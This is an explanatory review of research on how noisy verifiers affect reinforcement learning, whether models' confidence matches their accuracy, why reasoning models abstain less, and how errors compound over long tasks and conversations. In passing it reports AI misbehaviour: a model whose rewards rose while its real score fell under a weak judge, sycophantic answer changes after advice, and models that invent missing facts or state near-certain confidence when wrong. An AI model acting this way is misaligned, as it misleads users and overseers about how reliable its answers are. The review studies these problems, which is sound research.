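Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so *J* is 0.5. If half of the model's attempts are right, the average reward is 0.55 and the standard deviation is almost 0.5. Right answers get an average advantage of about +0.5 and wrong ones about −0.5, compared with +1 and −1 under a perfect verifier. The model therefore learns about half as fast, which matches the paper's statement that training with a *J* of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps.

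The delay grows as the model becomes more accurate, so a noisy verifier especially slows the step from mostly reliable to highly reliable. With a perfect verifier, *σ* shrinks as the model approaches full accuracy, which strengthens the remaining signal. With the faulty one, rewards keep varying even when almost every answer is right. By the same formula, learning is about three times slower when the model is right 90% of the time and about eight times slower at 99%.

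To test the theory, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the verifier's decisions at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt. The table shows the averages of five training runs.

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *J* | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
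| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The change at zero is as sharp as the theory predicts. The two verifiers with a *J* of 0.3 also gave different results, which suggests that accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting right ones. The claim that noise affects only the speed of learning is less certain, because training stopped after 1,410 steps while the noisy runs were still behind. Rad and colleagues say they don't know where those runs would have ended.

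A verifier can have high overall accuracy and still have a *J* of zero. If a model gets 90% of its attempts wrong, a verifier that rejects every attempt is 90% accurate, but the model learns nothing from it.

The theory doesn't explain why training on wrong labels improved the mathematics model's first attempts in both experiments. If a problem's label is always wrong, the verifier accepts no right answers and some wrong ones, so *J* is negative and accuracy should fall. But the formula treats each problem separately, so it leaves out what the model learns from one problem and applies to others, such as giving its final answer in the required form.

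### When an imperfect verifier is good enough

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and scored it on 90 others by the average share of tests its programs passed. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, there was a fixed chance that every test result for all its attempts would be reversed. The model scored 89.0% without noise, within one point of that at error rates up to 20%, and two points lower at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

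This kind of error is unusually mild. Reversing all the rewards in a group also reverses all the advantages, so at a 20% error rate, 80% of groups push the model in the right direction and 20% push it in the wrong one. On average, that leaves 60% of the original signal. Errors that affected each attempt separately scrambled the ranking within the group and did more harm. At a 10% error rate, the best scores were 85.4% and 86.4% with separate errors and about 89% with shared ones, compared with 90.0% without noise. Some of these figures come from only two training runs.

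Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language-model judges that predicted whether the code would pass, so that errors could depend on what the model had written. The model's best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the score later fell to 65.2% while the rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct results, but the smaller one also accepted more incorrect ones. Each result comes from a single training run.

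### Why the conclusions differ

| Experiment | Model and task | Errors | Check of the data | Training | Result compared with correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | The model's own mistakes as fixed labels | Missed some right answers | Same number of passes as Zhu and Kang | 5 points lower |
| Zhu and Kang, mathematics | Same | Same, with right answers removed | GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5 and samples checked by hand | 3 passes, 12,769 problems | 9 points lower on MATH-500 |
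| Zhu and Kang, databases | Five models, 32 to 685 billion parameters | Human mistakes in 62% of examples | Two people per correction | 10 passes, 600 examples | 5.7 to 12.1 points lower |
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | Random for each attempt | Public and hidden tests | 2 passes, 10,239 problems | 2.2 points lower at *J* = 0.7 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, Python | Random for each group of attempts | Known solutions passed all tests | About 260 steps, 374 problems | Within 1 point at 20% errors |

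Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the amount of noise. The most prominent losses in mathematics came from labels that were all wrong. Plesner and colleagues found little harm at error rates of up to 20%, and Zhu and Kang also found a loss of only 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong.

Whether the errors persist probably matters too. Suppose a verifier misjudges a random 20% of answers, with new mistakes on each pass through the data. Over ten passes, the model gets about eight correct signals and two wrong ones on each problem, so the correct signals outweigh the wrong ones. If 20% of the labels are permanently wrong, the model gets the same wrong signal on those problems in all ten passes, and further training reinforces the error. This would explain why the human mistakes in the database examples did so much damage. But no experiment in the table changed only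 the persistence of the errors, and the models, tasks and error rates differed as well.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, add that a wrong label can mislead a model only if the model sometimes produces that answer. Otherwise every attempt fails and the model learns nothing from the problem, which can still lower its accuracy. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems, its average on six mathematics benchmarks was 44.5% if a tenth of the labels were wrong answers it was unlikely ever to produce, and 36.1% if half were. At first, the model improved on both correctly and wrongly labelled problems, but later it fell behind on the wrongly labelled ones.

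### Correcting for errors

If the verifier's error rates are known, the rewards can be corrected. Cai and colleagues reduce each reward by the share of wrong answers accepted, then divide by *J*. With the verifier from the earlier example, an accepted answer then earns (1 − 0.3)/0.5 = 1.4 and a rejected one earns (0 − 0.3)/0.5 = −0.6. Right answers average 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1, and wrong answers average 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. GRPO would cancel this correction when it rescales the rewards in each group, so the corrected values have to skip that step. A second version reweights the updates and needs only the share of right answers rejected. The researchers report results close to those of noise-free training, even in tests where the errors didn't fit their assumptions exactly.

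Zhu and Kang tried the second version with half of the mathematics labels wrong and gave it the true error rates, but it didn't consistently improve results. It also failed on the database examples. An average error rate doesn't identify which labels are wrong, so the correction treats a problem with a permanently wrong label like any other. Yang and colleagues instead replace a suspicious label with the model's own most frequent answer if that answer is stable and becoming more common. This raised the 36.1% to 44.9%. Their method could also reinforce a mistake the model often makes, although it still helped on average when the wrong labels were answers the model produced.

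### Lower accuracy or more variation?

Like most of the pretraining experiments, these measured accuracy, not agreement between repeated runs, so the evidence on consistency is indirect.

With 40% random errors, the model trained by Plesner and colleagues solved 75.6% of problems on one attempt, down from 81.4% without noise. Given 16 attempts, it solved as many as it did without noise. It could apparently find the same solutions but did so less reliably, which is consistent with greater variation in its answers. This comparison rests on two or three training runs and 90 problems.

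The systematic errors in the mathematics experiment had a different effect. The model trained on its own mistakes did better than the base model with one attempt but up to 6.1 points worse with several, and its probabilities were more concentrated than after training on correct labels. It probably varied less from run to run and made some of the same mistakes more consistently. The theory in *Rate or Fate?* similarly predicts that, with enough training, a *J* above zero pushes the model towards always being right on a problem, and a *J* below zero towards always being wrong. Random noise slows this, so the model spends longer in the middle range, where its answers change from run to run.

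## Does a model's confidence match its accuracy?

A wrong answer does less harm if the user can tell that it may be wrong. A model's confidence could give that warning, but only if it matches the model's accuracy. Researchers use the word "confidence" for three different quantities:

- Token probability is the probability the model gives to the tokens of its answer. It is easiest to use in multiple-choice tests, where one letter is the whole answer.
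- Stated confidence is what the model writes about its own answer, in words ("I'm fairly sure") or as a number ("80%").
- Agreement across repeated runs can also stand for confidence. A model that names Paris in nine runs out of ten has 90% agreement.

A model's stated confidence, its token probabilities and its consistency across repeated runs can differ on the same question. A model may write "95% sure" after an answer that it gives in only six runs out of ten, because it produces the number by predicting tokens, as it does any other text. Token probability is hard to interpret when the answer is a sentence, because different wordings of the same answer divide the probability between them. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are each less likely than the meaning they share.

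### Measuring the mismatch

The most common measure is expected calibration error. Researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the answers.

Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence, of which 35 are right, and 50 at 60% confidence, of which 30 are right. Accuracy is 70% in the first group and 60% in the second, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

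A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. If the model had attached 65% to all 100 answers, its error would be zero, because 65 of them are right, but a user couldn't tell which ones to check. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Attaching 65% to every answer scores 0.5, and using the two levels of confidence scores only about 0.55.

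### Grouping answers by meaning

Agreement has the same problem with wording as token probability. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar addressed it in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) with a measure called semantic entropy. The method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, and calculates

−Σ *p* ln *p*,

where *p* is each group's share of the answers. If eight of ten answers mean Canberra and two mean Sydney, the semantic entropy is 0.50. If all ten mean Canberra it is zero, however differently they phrase it. Counting ten different phrasings as ten answers would instead give 2.3, the highest possible value, although the model never changed its answer.

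Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, propose a simpler measure called answer instability. They extract a short final answer, such as a number or an option letter, from each response and calculate the entropy of those answers directly. They gave 130 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, running each five times at a temperature of 0.7, and scored the most common answer.

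| Five answers to the same prompt | Cases | Most common answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 421 | 40 (9.5%) |
| Not all the same | 99 | 61 (61.6%) |

Disagreement among the five answers was a strong warning sign, but for 40 of the 101 errors the model gave the same wrong answer all five times. No measure based on repeating the question can detect these errors. Training on a widely copied mistake or a permanently wrong label could produce them.

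Agreement also overstated accuracy. The paper's figures imply that when four of the five answers matched, the majority answer was right slightly less than half the time. Agreement of 80% therefore doesn't mean an 80% chance of being right, and it is a reason to check the answer.

The method's best AUROC by far, 0.96, came from thirty prompts that set a rule, such as writing a sentence without digits. A program checked whether the model had obeyed, and Arana and colleagues treated the program's verdict as the model's "answer" and measured how much it varied. This result is less useful than it looks, because anyone who has such a program can simply check the text. On mathematics and multiple-choice questions, the AUROC was 0.68 and 0.66. The researchers also found that their measure did as well as semantic entropy, but they acknowledge that the two are functionally equivalent on tasks with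 such short answers. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the simpler measure would work on longer answers, where grouping by meaning matters most.

### Why base models are often well calibrated

Pretraining doesn't ask a model how sure it is, but it does penalise misplaced probability. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain how this can produce calibration over meanings. Suppose that on many questions a base model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning, which is right only 60% of the time. If the wrong answers count as a single alternative, its average penalty is

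−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696.

Reducing the 70% to 60% would lower the penalty to 0.673. If training has removed every easy improvement like this, the model's probabilities must match its accuracy. For the same reason, 70% was the best prediction for the disputed date of the bridge.

The model writes one token at a time, so it can shift probability from one meaning to another only if it can estimate, before writing the first token, how its answers will divide among those meanings. That is feasible for the capital of France and much harder for a problem that takes ten steps of calculation. The researchers therefore predicted that base models would be well calibrated when they answered directly, and that written reasoning could break the calibration. They had no reason to expect calibration after training on preferences or rewards, because such training no longer minimises the penalty on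 the next token.

Over 650 experiments tested open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. For each question, 50 answers were sampled at a temperature of 1 and grouped by meaning. The largest group's share of the answers served as the model's confidence, and that group's answer was checked for correctness. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, including models with under a billion parameters. Whether they replied with a word or a sentence made little difference.

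When base models wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems, they became underconfident. On school mathematics, the most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 attempts contained mistakes that led to other answers. In a further test that supported the explanation, the researchers trained a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, how often a model would give each answer. The models whose answers it predicted well were also better calibrated.

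Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when none of these improvements are left, but they only argue, without proving it, that pretraining comes close to that state. Their argument also assumes that the questions resemble the training text. They expect a model to be miscalibrated on common misconceptions, where it may correctly estimate how often people write a myth and still be overconfident that the myth is true.

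### How post-training changes confidence

Rewarding correct answers can undo this calibration. Suppose a model gives answer A with a probability of 60% and answer B with 40%, and each is correct with that same probability. If the model samples from its probabilities, it is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If it always answers A, it is right 60% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the model's probability for A towards 100%, although A is no more likely to be true than before. At 100%, the model is more accurate than it was, but it gives the same answer every time and is right only 60% of the time.

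The experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues fit this account. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through preference training with DPO. This comparison covers only one family of models, but it suggests that the type of post-training matters. Fine-tuning on examples still penalises misplaced probability on the next token, while DPO doesn't.

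OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits post-training with improving GPT-4's performance on measures of factuality. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites the same report as evidence that reinforcement learning often erodes calibration. Both claims can be true because a model that always gives its best guess is wrong less often, but its answers show less of its uncertainty.

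In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, recent agents stated their confidence more accurately than older ones. But the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested with penalties for wrong answers still answered too often. A model's stated confidence can thus become more accurate without the model acting on it. Neither study compared the same model before and after post-training, so neither shows which stage of training was responsible.

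### Reasoning training and lost refusals

Some questions should not get a confident answer, such as how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight isn't given. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some lack necessary information, some rest on a false premise, and others have no known answer. A model could abstain by saying it didn't know or by pointing out what was missing. Another language model judged the responses and was right on 88% of a sample that people had checked.

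The researchers compared two models fine-tuned for reasoning with the ordinary assistants they were made from. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B was made from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B from Qwen2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained on unanswerable questions 24% less often on average. They also abstained less on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning training had made them more accurate.

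These pairs don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because they differ in all of their reasoning training. A separate test comes closer by using Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Fine-tuning on examples and training on preferences mostly increased abstention, except on questions that lacked necessary context. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers then reduced abstention. This is probably because such training mostly uses problems that have an answer, so a reply that asks for missing information earns no reward.

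Giving models more time to reason did not reliably make them abstain more. Raising the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens increased its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat or fell. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The written reasoning often contained doubts that were absent from the final answer, and some models invented information missing from the question. An instruction describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model, which suggests that the training had not entirely removed the ability to abstain.

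*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* by Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) also found that reasoning models are worse at declining to answer, according to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025). The latter paper adds that the models' internal activity reflects whether a problem is solvable, even when they answer an unsolvable one. If so, the fault is more that models have learned to answer impossible questions than that they fail to detect them.

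According to Damani and colleagues, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning can also help models state their confidence more accurately, because they examine an answer before rating it. Mei and colleagues (2025) found that such introspection can help, but that reasoning models are often overconfident and can become more so when they reason for longer.

These findings are compatible because they concern different behaviour. A model can learn to state a realistic confidence in its answers and still give a definite answer when it should ask for the dog's weight. The two kinds of study also use different questions. A stated confidence of 40% makes sense for a difficult trivia question with one correct answer, but not for a question that nobody could answer as it stands. *AbstentionBench* tested models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and o1, so its figures don't describe current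 commercial models.

### Changing an answer after advice

Confidence should also determine how a model responds to disagreement. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right on a question with two options, and receives advice from an independent source that is right equally often. If the advice agrees, the chance that the model is right rises to

(0.7 × 0.7)/(0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 84%.

If the advice disagrees, the chance that the model's answer is correct falls to 50%. The model should then become less confident, and changing the answer is no worse than keeping it. A calibrated model would treat agreement and disagreement from this source as equally strong evidence in opposite directions.

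Researchers at Google DeepMind and University College London tested how models respond to advice. According to Okoone's *LLMs exhibit volatile confidence dynamics*, an article for business readers, a model first chose between two options, then received advice from a second model and made a final choice. In some trials the first model could see its original answer, and in others the researchers hid it.

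Models changed their answers less often when they could see their earlier answers. An earlier answer adds little evidence about the question, so seeing it shouldn't make much difference. The models also gave too much weight to advice that opposed their first choice and too little to advice that supported it. The same model can therefore keep its answer in one conversation and readily change it in another, depending on what the prompt contains.

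The article suggests that training on human feedback encourages models to give in to users. This is the usual explanation for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, but the experiment the article describes doesn't test the cause. The article also gives no figures, so it is better evidence for the direction of the two effects than for their size.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can train a model to state its confidence accurately by making the reward depend on it. Damani and colleagues use the reward

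*c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. The squared term is known as the Brier score.

If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the model receives 1 − (1 − *q*)² with probability *p* and −*q*² otherwise. The average reward is

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

A square can't be negative, so the average reward is greatest when *q* equals *p*. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.20. The ordinary reward for correctness averages 0.60 in both cases, so it gives the model no reason to state its confidence accurately.

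With the best choice of *q*, the average reward is *p*². This increases with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the first term, the reward would be only the squared penalty, and a model could earn the maximum by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence.

Some other penalties would fail in the same way even with the first term. A logarithmic penalty also favours honest confidence, but it penalises uncertain answers too heavily. An answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would earn zero.

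The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the training examples, so that those questions came with too little evidence. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other accuracy | Other calibration error |
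|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness (second row) seems to have claimed near certainty about everything. It got 37% of HotpotQA questions wrong, and its calibration error was also 0.37, as it would be if it always stated 100% confidence. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Its calibration error was therefore lower than the base model's because it was more accurate, not because its confidence was more realistic.

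The base model was also badly overconfident. This need not contradict Nakkiran and colleagues' finding, because they measured agreement among sampled answers, while Damani and colleagues asked the model to write its confidence as a number. On the six other datasets, the base model's figures imply an average stated confidence of about 93%, if it was overconfident throughout. Training for correctness raised this to nearly 100% and barely changed accuracy. Reinforcement learning made stated confidence less reliable on new subjects, but much of the overconfidence was there before training.

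The classifier is a fairer comparison than the model trained only for correctness, which had no training in stating its confidence. The classifier was a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether an answer was right. The new reward did only slightly better than the classifier, though it needed one model instead of two. In a separate experiment on mathematics, both approaches had a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for a model trained only for correctness.

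Damani and colleagues also separated the effect of the reward from the effect of reasoning about uncertainty, and found that the reward reduced error much more. Asking the model trained only for correctness to analyse its doubts before stating its confidence reduced its error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

An average error of 0.21 on unfamiliar subjects is still large. When the researchers sampled the same question repeatedly, the trained model also sometimes gave several incompatible answers high confidences that added up to more than 100%. Later papers build on this reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) tries to improve calibration without losing much accuracy, while *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) compares a target based on entropy with one based on the Brier score.

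### Hiding errors and causing them

When a model has to answer, miscalibration mostly hides errors rather than causing them. In the HotpotQA experiment, the model trained with the confidence reward made about as many mistakes as the one trained only for correctness, but its confidence gave users a better indication of which answers were wrong. Overconfidence also doesn't make answers vary, since training that concentrates probability on one answer usually makes a model more consistent, whether or not that answer is right.

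Miscalibration causes errors when a decision depends on confidence. Suppose a system looks up the answer whenever a model's confidence is below 80%, and the lookup is always correct. With the 100 answers from the calibration example, the system would accept the 50 given at 90% confidence and look up the rest. If 90% of the accepted answers were right, the system would make five errors, but only 35 are right, so it would make 15. If the model had stated 70% confidence for those 50, the system would have looked them up too and made no errors.

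Confidence that better matches accuracy can help a model decide whether to abstain, ask for missing information, hand a task to a person or give way to criticism. It can also help in choosing between several answers. When Damani and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers from the model trained with their reward, weighting each answer's vote by its stated confidence gave higher accuracy than a simple majority vote.

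## What happens when a model builds on its own mistakes?

When a model makes a mistake during a long task, the mistake becomes part of the text the model has to continue, so later steps can depend on it. A mistake in a short answer does limited damage because the answer soon ends.

Pretraining gives a model little practice at handling its own mistakes. The model predicts each token of a text that people wrote, and its predictions don't change the text. If it favours "Sydney" where the text says "Canberra", training penalises the error, but the model's next prediction still follows "Canberra". In use, "Sydney" would stay in the text, and the model would have to continue from it. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias.

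### Copying an expert who never gets lost

People who train robots and game-playing programs ran into the same problem earlier. A program that learns to steer by copying a good driver is trained only on the situations a good driver gets into. If the driver always keeps to the middle of the road, the program has no examples of how to return from the edge.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how much mistakes can compound when a learner imitates an expert. Suppose the learner makes the wrong choice with probability *ε* in the situations the expert encounters. Over a task of *T* steps, it can make up to *T*²*ε* mistakes, because a single error can lead it into unfamiliar situations where it gets all the remaining steps wrong. If its errors didn't affect later steps, it would make only *Tε* mistakes.

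A simple case is a program that labels work shifts alternately "day" and "night" based on the previous label. If it writes "day" twice in a row, every later label is wrong until a second slip restores the correct order. With a slip rate of 0.1%, a program that was always given the correct previous label would make 0.1 mistakes in 100 shifts on average. A formula by Kääriäinen, which Ross and colleagues cite, gives 4.7 mistakes for a program that relies on its own labels. For 200 shifts it gives 17.7, so doubling the length almost quadruples the errors.

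Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act and asks the expert what it would have done in each situation the learner reached. The learner then trains on all the examples collected so far, and the process repeats. With this method, mistakes grow roughly in proportion to the length of the task if the expert could recover from a wrong move within a few steps. If the expert could not recover, the guarantee may be no better than before.

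The quadratic result is a worst case, and in much ordinary text early mistakes do less damage. A wrong date in one paragraph of an essay doesn't necessarily make the next paragraph wrong. A calculation or a computer program is more like the shift labels, because later steps use earlier results.

### What 99% per step adds up to

A common argument against long tasks needs only one multiplication. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 100 steps without an error with a probability of 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the length of task that a model completes with probability *s*, given an accuracy of *p* per step:

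*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693, so a gain of less than one percentage point lets it complete tasks ten times as long with the same odds.

The calculation assumes that every step has the same, independent chance of success and that the model never repairs an error, but these assumptions may not hold. If a model is perfect on half of its tasks and 98% accurate per step on the rest, it still averages 99% per step but completes 57% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%. Recovery changes the result more. A model that caught and fixed nine out of ten errors would in effect be 99.9% accurate per step and complete 90% of the tasks. But if one error makes the next more likely, 37% is too high.

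### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether this happens with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error.

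The researchers also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy by this measure still fell as the conversation grew longer, which the simple calculation doesn't predict. The drop might have come from the length of the text or from the mistakes in it.

To find out, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with made-up ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history was entirely correct, small models still did worse than at the start, so length alone did some harm, while models with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect. But the more errors the history contained, the worse models of every size performed. The researchers call this self-conditioning. It plausibly happens because pretraining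 trains models to produce likely continuations, and a text full of wrong sums is most likely to continue with another wrong sum.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because training rewarded them for correct results instead of likely continuations, or because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation, so they worked on each turn afresh. The second explanation has some support, since ordinary models also improved when the researchers showed them only the last few turns. Showing only recent turns works for a running total, because the latest figure contains everything the model needs, but it would fail on a task that depends on much earlier turns.

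Because of how the turns were scored, this result shows that reasoning models avoided new errors, but not that they repaired old ones. When told to recheck the total at every turn, Gemma 3 models improved at first but then reached their text limit, while the Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and often made mistakes in the check.

Reasoning also let models do more steps in one turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If errors were independent and permanent, GPT-5 would have needed 99.99% accuracy per step to reach that result. These are 2025 models, so the figures are weak evidence of the limits of current ones.

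Self-conditioning is harder to measure in realistic work. The researchers read other people's notes on failed agent runs and looked for cases where an agent kept repeating or building on an earlier mistake. They estimate that this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on a shopping benchmark and 48% in a simulated household. These rough estimates don't establish what causes the pattern, because an agent may also repeat a failed action when it can't generate a better one.

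### Tasks that arrive in pieces

In a conversation, a model can give a wrong answer because it responds before the user has provided all the facts. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem about a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60, while two melt every 15 minutes. He gains only 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. If the user mentions the melting last, a model may already have answered "three hours", and that answer stays in the conversation.

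The researchers split six kinds of tasks, including programming, database queries, mathematics and summaries, into pieces of this sort. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The researchers tested 15 models in more than 200,000 conversations, with ten conversations per task. Scores averaged 39% lower than when the models received the original instruction in one message. This is a relative loss, so a score of 90 would become about 55. When the models received all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so splitting and rephrasing the instructions explains little of the loss.

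The team then asked whether the models had lost ability or become more erratic. For each task, they measured ability by the 90th percentile of the ten scores and unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Ability fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a good run fell from 83 to 71 points and a bad run from 70 to 20.

The added variation is real, but these measures can make a drop in the average chance of success appear almost entirely as unreliability. Four of the six kinds of task were scored as either right or wrong. Suppose a model's chance of success on every such task falls from 90% to 60%. It will still succeed on nearly every task in at least two of ten runs, which keeps the 90th percentile at 100. Measured ability therefore hardly changes, while measured unreliability, the gap between the percentiles, grows from about 30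 points to about 95.

Clearer evidence that the earlier conversation did harm comes from a further test on four of the kinds of task.

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating the earlier ones each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
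| One piece per turn, then all pieces listed at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, GPT-4o ended up with the same list of facts as in the second row, but it scored 14 points lower. The main difference was the earlier conversation, including the model's own attempts. The conference version of the paper, Laban and colleagues (2026), adds that the final message told the model its earlier solutions were wrong. The model received credit for its best answer in any turn, so the scoring favoured the longer conversations.

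Laban and colleagues found that models often proposed a complete solution too early, filled gaps with assumptions, and then relied too much on their earlier attempts. Good and bad runs still differed by about 30 points with the temperature set to zero. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much performance as the others, and their responses were 33% longer, which gave them more room for assumptions. Reasoning helped a great deal in the running-total experiment, where each turn contained everything the model needed. In Laban's conversations, however, the early turns lacked facts that reasoning could not supply, so the model had to ask for them, wait, or be ready to discard its answer.

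The simulated users behaved more simply than people do. They revealed one piece of information at a time, never changed their minds, and had always provided everything the model needed by the end of the conversation, so the researchers think their figures underestimate the problem. They advise users to collect all their requirements in one message and start a new conversation.

According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team later repeated the tests on newer models and found that the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. In Python programming, some models lost only 10% to 20%. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the two losses were measured against different baselines. According to the article, the baseline for the 33% was performance with all the pieces in one message, while for the 39% it was performance with the original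 instruction. With the newer baseline, the old loss would have been about 36%.

Long conversations don't necessarily cause trouble if the important information comes at the beginning. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) gave seven newer models one standing rule, such as a fixed answer format, and tested whether they still followed it after 3 to 12 turns. The average score was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, scoring 62.4% overall and declining by ten points. In 89% of all failures, the model could still state the rule when asked, so it had not lost the information. The study ran only 125 tests per model, and its main judge, GPT-5.4, was also one of the models tested, though two other judges largely agreed with it.

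### Longer reasoning and more varied errors

Errors can repeat from run to run or change each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the balance between the two by splitting a model's error into bias, its average distance from the right answer, and variance, the scatter around that average:

error = bias² + variance.

Model A from the first section always fails the same questions, so none of its error is variance. Model B has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, model B's bias² is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so variance makes up 80% of its error.

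The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The share of error due to variance rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the rise, so the team also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Variance again made up a larger share of the error in the long attempts, although accuracy was similar.

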